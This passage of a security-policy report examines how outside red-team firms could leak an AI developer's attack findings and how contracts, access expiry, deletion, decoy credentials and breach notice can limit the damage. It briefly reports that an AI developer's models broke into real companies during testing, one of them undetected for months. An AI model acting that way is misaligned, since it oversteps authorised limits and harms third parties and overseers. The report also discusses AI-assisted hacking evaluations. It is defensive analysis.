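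The test had important limits, however. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that the public version has. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the earlier model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, "Elite". Stealing a leading developer's weights may involve Elite-level problems.

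The absence of defenders matters particularly for the value of a red-team file, because an AI agent that explores a network by trial and error will probably make a lot of noise. A thief can learn from the file where to go and what the defenders fail to notice, and knowing what they miss remains valuable even when exploration costs almost nothing. Cheap attacks may therefore reduce the value of lists of flaws much more than the value of knowledge about detection. Standing access would also keep most of its value.

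AI also makes small testing firms easier to attack. A firm with 30 employees may have avoided serious attacks partly because no skilled hacker had the time. At a few hundred dollars per attempt, an attacker could try every company known to work with an AI developer. METR's attackers were already using AI agents heavily in May. The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and said attackers were combining widely available frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access. It said the weaknesses they exploited were not new, so a firm with good basic security should stop many of these attacks.

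Safeguards on the leading models will not prevent this for long. In 2026 AISI found that the best open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so if the gap stays the same, open models could have similar abilities between March and June 2027. A large state may not have to wait, since it can build its own systems or steal access to someone else's.

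Defenders can use the same models, but perhaps not as quickly. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a victim's server, but a defender who lets an agent change a working system may cause the damage they were trying to prevent. A small testing firm has fewer people to supervise such agents than an AI developer does.

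Cheap attacks could make testing more or less worthwhile in the example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they double the developer's chance of losing its weights to 20 percent, and that testing still removes three-tenths of the risk, which is now 6 percentage points. If a stolen file still adds 20 points, the chance of a breach at the testers would have to reach 30 percent before testing stopped being worthwhile. If the file adds only 10, that chance would have to reach 60 percent. More dangerous attackers can therefore strengthen the case for an outside red team, even though they also threaten the team itself.

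The greater challenge to private testers may come from the developer's own models. Anthropic already uses its models to look for weaknesses in its isolated test environments, and OpenAI is making AI-assisted testing part of its routine. If these systems find most of what an outside team would have found, the outside team might reduce the chance of weight theft by only 1 more percentage point. If a stolen file still adds 20 points, a 5 percent chance of a breach would cancel that gain. An outside team would then be worth hiring only if it found what the developer's models and staff miss, such as a receptionist who can be talked into opening a door or an assumption that everyone in the company shares.

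## How a developer can limit what a red-team breach would reveal

An AI developer has little control over whether spies attack its red team, but it can limit what they would find. In the break-even example, if a stolen file did half as much harm, the developer could tolerate twice the yearly chance of a breach. Most of the safeguards slow the testers down or make the simulated attack less realistic, so a developer that adopted all of them in full might lose some of the benefit of the testing.

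Financial regulators have dealt with this problem for years. British regulators have used CBEST, a programme of simulated attacks on banks and other financial companies, since 2014. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), better known as DORA, requires similar tests of major banks, exchanges and insurers. The TIBER-EU framework provides practical guidance for those tests, and the ECB also offers it to organisations that want to run such tests voluntarily.

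### Keeping the findings on the client's systems

A developer can have testers write their notes and report in a workspace on the developer's own machines, which they reach through a remote screen with downloading switched off. The testing firm then holds no findings for a thief to steal. A FireEye client whose findings had never left such a workspace would have had much less to worry about after the 2020 breach.

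The workspace has to be separate from the network under test. Otherwise the defenders, or a spy already inside the network, might find the notes. The testers' attack servers are harder to deal with, because captured passwords and files pass through them on the way out of the network. The developer would have to host those servers too, or insist that the testers wipe them often.

Testers would work more slowly without their usual software. They might also lose some independence, since the developer could read unfinished findings and press the testers to soften their conclusions. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires testing firms to tell the regulator if they suspect a client of this. An AI developer's testers have no equivalent regulator, but their contract could let them report such pressure directly to the developer's board.

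### Access that expires

If the testers need accounts, the developer can make each one expire after a few days unless somebody renews it. It can also tie each account to one computer with a cryptographic key that cannot be copied from the computer's hardware, so that a stolen password does not work from another machine. Tying access to a computer would have helped at Mimecast, where the attacker used a stolen certificate from internet addresses that did not belong to the company. Expiry would have helped Malwarebytes, whose unused email product could still read messages. Neither measure stops an intruder who has taken over the tester's computer while the account is open.

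Testers also create their own access by breaking in, and the developer cannot set an expiry date on a backdoor it doesn't know about. The European Union's detailed rules for DORA tests therefore require testers to use "scope and date kill switches", which stop their tools from working outside the agreed systems or after an agreed date. Testers must also have a procedure for backups, because restoring one could bring back a backdoor they had removed. A date limit might have disabled the forgotten web shell that let CISA's red team into its client's network.

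Expiring access makes it harder to imitate a patient attacker. The SVR was active at FireEye for a few hours a week, and a red team following that pattern would have to renew its access many times, each time risking that the defenders might notice.

### Dividing what the testers know

A testing firm can give each tester only part of the information. One tester might handle phishing and another the computing clusters, and neither could open the other's notes. A spy who bribed one tester or took over one laptop would get only that tester's information. Such divisions might have kept some of Trenchant's exploits from Peter Williams, its general manager, although someone in that position can often get around them.

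Limiting what each tester can see probably weakens the test more than any other safeguard. A red team's main skill is combining small flaws into a working attack route, and somebody has to see all the pieces to do that. The teams are also small, with an EU minimum of a manager and two testers. A reasonable compromise would be for the manager and one senior tester to see complete routes, while specialists see only the systems they are working on.

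The EU rules require the client to give the testers the defenders' report on the attack. Both sides need it for the replay, but afterwards the testing firm knows which routes worked and which steps nobody noticed. An AI developer could let the testers read the report in the developer's own workspace without taking a copy.

### Repairing the worst flaws before the report

In a CBEST test, a threat-intelligence firm studies the client before the attack begins. If the firm finds a major flaw, it must immediately tell the client's control group (the few insiders who know about the test). The client may repair the flaw, and the testers can then simulate the flaw during the attack so that the repair does not disadvantage them.

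An AI developer could extend this rule to the attack itself, using the weekly progress reports that the EU rules require. It could then fix the most dangerous flaws before anyone described them together in a final report. F5's thieves would have gained less if the company had fixed more of its known flaws sooner. However, a sudden repair may alert the defenders to the test, and it prevents the testers from learning whether anyone would have noticed an attacker using the flaw.

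### How long a stolen report stays useful

Suppose a red team records 40 findings and the developer repairs half of the remaining ones every 45 days. After *t* days, 40 × (1/2)^(t/45) findings are still open. These numbers are invented, but 40 is a plausible total. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* cites 469 successful tactics across 13 CBEST tests, or about 36 per test, though one flaw may allow several tactics.

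Some flaws take much longer to repair because they are part of a system's design. For example, the developer may be unable to replace an old login server quickly because many programs depend on it. The last column covers the case where four of the 40 findings are design flaws that stay open for years.

| Days after the report | Still open, if all are ordinary flaws | Still open, if four are design flaws |
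|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 45 | 20 | 22 |
| 90 | 10 | 13 |
| 180 | 2 or 3 | 6 |
| 360 | Probably none | 4 |

Even in the more favourable case, a thief who took the report on day 90 would still have ten open flaws, though these might not form a working route. If a route needs five particular flaws and the developer repairs each one independently at this rate, the chance that all five are still open is about 1 in 10 on day 30 and 1 in 1,000 on day 90. The real chance of a working route would be higher, because a thief could find a way around a missing step and the flaws that are hardest to repair often belong to the same old system. Even so, the developer should try to close at least one step in every route within the first few weeks, rather than start with the easiest repairs.

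The example also shows that deleting the report is still worthwhile after the developer has made most of its repairs, because deletion helps most with flaws that stay open. A "flaw-day" is one day that one open flaw is in the testing firm's files. If the firm kept the report for three years, the 36 ordinary flaws would account for about 2,340 flaw-days and the four design flaws for 4,380. Deleting the report on day 90 would avoid only a quarter of the flaw-days from the ordinary flaws, but 92 percent of those from the design flaws.

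A half-life of 45 days may be optimistic. British regulators follow a company's repairs for six to 12 months after a CBEST test, and sometimes longer. If the half-life were 90 days, 20 ordinary flaws would still be open on day 90.

### Deletion with proof

Besides deleting captured passwords and keys, testers under the EU rules must securely dispose of other data from the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) includes a model clause requiring the firm to destroy all security-related information about the client after the contract and relationship end. That clause would not suit continuous testing, such as SpecterOps does at OpenAI, because the relationship might last for years. The developer would instead need a fixed deadline for the firm to destroy each report, such as 30 days after delivery.

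Nobody can prove that every copy of the findings has been deleted. But if the firm stores them only in encrypted form and the developer holds the only key, the developer can destroy the key and make every encrypted copy unreadable, including any in forgotten backups. Destroying the key doesn't affect text that somebody pasted into an email. To find such text, an auditor could search the firm's mailboxes and laptops for the test's code name and distinctive phrases from the report.

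Bit9 would have limited the damage from its breach if it had deleted its old signing certificate. But deletion destroys evidence. Anthropic was able to discover its models' attacks on real companies months later only because the records of those tests still existed. A testing firm may also need its records if a client accuses it of exceeding its instructions. The developer could keep the only full copy offline and give the firm a right to consult it in a dispute.

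Clients sometimes encourage firms to keep too many old findings. The ECB suggests asking prospective testers for a sample report and whether they can demonstrate vulnerabilities they have found in "other similar environments". A firm with a large archive of old findings could give an impressive answer, even though the ECB also tells firms not to use one client's information for another. It would be safer to ask for a report on an invented company. The ECB also strongly recommends hiring a different firm for every test, which brings in new ideas but exposes the client's secrets to more firms.

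### Noticing a theft

A red-team report can include a realistic decoy username and password that open nothing. If anyone tries to use them, the developer gets an alarm. If each copy has a different decoy, the alarm also shows which copy leaked. This takes very little work, as long as the testers and the client's repair staff know which credentials are false.

Decoys work best against thieves who try out what they steal. The SVR tried passwords and keys it found in Microsoft's stolen email, so a decoy among them might have shown which messages it was exploiting. Decoys won't expose a thief who only reads the report or who uses only a single real credential.

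The developer can also monitor the testers as if they were intruders and compare its records with the testers' own log every day. An action that no tester recognises may be a mistake, or somebody else may be using the testers' access. This comparison might have revealed the January 2026 break-in by one of Anthropic's models long before it came to light in August.

Monitoring the testers takes a lot of staff time, and the ordinary defenders cannot do it without learning about the test, so the work falls to the control group. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* advises keeping this group as small as possible, usually with one expert for each system under test. A few people with other jobs will struggle to watch the testers around the clock.

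A developer could test whether these arrangements work. CBEST already calls for companies to consider attacks through an insider or a supplier. An AI developer could give one group of testers an earlier red team's report and a second group nothing, then compare how far each gets and how soon the defenders notice. The difference would roughly measure the harm from a stolen file, which was an assumption in the break-even example.

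### What financial regulators ask of testing firms

All three sets of financial rules restrict information about a test to people who need it and recommend a code name for the test or the client. They differ more on the testing firm's own security.

| Rules | The testing firm's own security | If something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CBEST | Accreditation by the Bank of England, and minimum security terms in the contract | The client tells the regulator at once if it suspects that the test is no longer secret |
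| TIBER-EU | Certified security management, with stricter terms in an optional model contract | The model contract has the firm report security incidents to the client immediately |
| DORA | Independent assurance or an audit report on how the firm protects the client's confidential information | Testers' clean-up duties include "potential breach notification", with no deadline |

CBEST relies heavily on choosing trustworthy firms. The firms must belong to CREST, a security-industry membership body with an enforceable code of conduct. The client must also remove machine names, network addresses and similar details from reports before sending them to the regulator, which makes the regulator's copy much less useful to a thief.

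DORA has more legal force. According to the text reproduced by Springlex (2022), contracts must ensure that storing, sending or destroying the results creates no risk for the client. In exceptional cases, a client may hire testers who lack the required experience, references or insurance, but the rules still require passwords to be deleted and backdoors removed.

The ECB's model contract is the most specific of the three about the firm's own network. The firm has to commission regular penetration tests of the systems that hold the client's information, log all access to that information, and allow the client to audit it. But these terms are only suggestions, and a small firm might find them expensive.

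The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises testers on collecting, storing, sending and destroying test data. The guide is voluntary for private companies, so it would bind a testing firm only if the client wrote it into the contract.

An AI developer could put most of these terms in its contracts immediately, without a regulator requiring them. It could also remove technical details, as the British do, and give a government a version of the report that shows the test took place but not how to repeat the attack. It would need its own rules for testers' accounts on unreleased models without safeguards, a risk banks don't face.

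Accreditation would be harder to copy and could backfire. CREST publishes a register of the firms approved for CBEST, so anyone can look up who might hold a British bank's secrets. There are far fewer leading AI developers than banks, so a public list of their approved testers would give spies a short list of targets.

### What a breached tester should tell its client

The ECB's model clause requires the firm to report immediately any security incident "regarding the agreed upon services". But a firm might decide that an intrusion into its email or accounts department had nothing to do with those services, or wait until it was sure that somebody had taken the client's data. FireEye could not tell clients whether their data had been taken in its first weeks of investigation, and Microsoft took nearly two months to report that hackers were using what they had found in its email.

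A better clause would apply as soon as the firm suspected an intrusion into any system or mailbox that had held the developer's information. It could require a first warning within 24 hours, by telephone because the intruder may be reading the firm's email. The developer mainly needs to know which of its files and credentials were on the affected systems, and when the intruder could have reached them. It can then suspend the testers' access and start fixing the open findings without waiting for proof of theft. The firm should send corrections as it learns more.

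FireEye announced the theft quickly by the standards of public disclosure, but a clause requiring notice within 24 hours would probably have given its clients at least several more days. Some early warnings will be false alarms. Police may also ask for an investigation to be kept quiet, so the contract should still require the firm to warn the client privately wherever the law allows.

### What California and New York would require

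State AI laws would seldom require anyone to report a breach at a red team. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include unauthorised access to model weights, or theft of them, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Stealing a red-team report would not count, because the thief would not have accessed the weights. Even if the thief then used the report to copy the weights, the developer would not have to report it under this category unless somebody was killed or injured.

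Another heading covers catastrophic harm, including more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property in a single incident. It applies only if an AI model does something dangerous in that incident, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Both laws count intangible property, so a lawyer might argue that an AI agent acting alone had triggered the duty by stealing very valuable weights. This argument seems weak, because the developer would still have its own copy.

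Where the duty to report applies, it falls on the developer and not the testing firm, although members of the public may submit reports and the firm presumably could too. California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Both shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's reports go to its Department of Financial Services, which can pass them to other government bodies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law lets a large developer argue that somebody else, such as a contractor, caused the harm, but this doesn't excuse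 a failure to report.

The laws could affect red teams indirectly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. If a developer promised in its framework that testers would keep no findings on their own systems and then broke the promise, New York could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. The maximum was $10 million before lawmakers amended the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer can avoid the risk by promising less, so the penalty gives it little reason to make specific commitments about contractors.

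### Whether FireEye's approach could work for secret findings

FireEye could publish detection rules for its stolen tools, but a testing firm whose findings were stolen could not publish those findings, because that would reveal its clients' unfixed flaws to other attackers. The firm could still announce the breach without naming clients, and describe the intruders' methods so that other testing firms could search for them. If the stolen findings included a flaw in a widely used product, the firm could tell the product's maker, who could fix it for all users. The ECB's model contract already requires testers to report such flaws when they find them.

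The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) publishes some lessons from secret tests by combining findings from banks, insurers, asset managers and other companies, so readers can learn about common weaknesses without knowing who had them. Publishing these lessons comes too late to help the victim of a theft. The approach would also be difficult to apply to leading AI developers, because there are so few that readers might guess which one a finding described.

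The closest equivalent to FireEye's rules would be a private set of detection rules. For each serious finding, the red team could write a rule to detect anyone using that route and deliver it with the report. If the report leaked, the rules would already be written, and the developer could switch them on for every flaw it had not yet repaired. Unlike FireEye's rules, they would stay hidden from the thieves as long as the developer kept the only copy.
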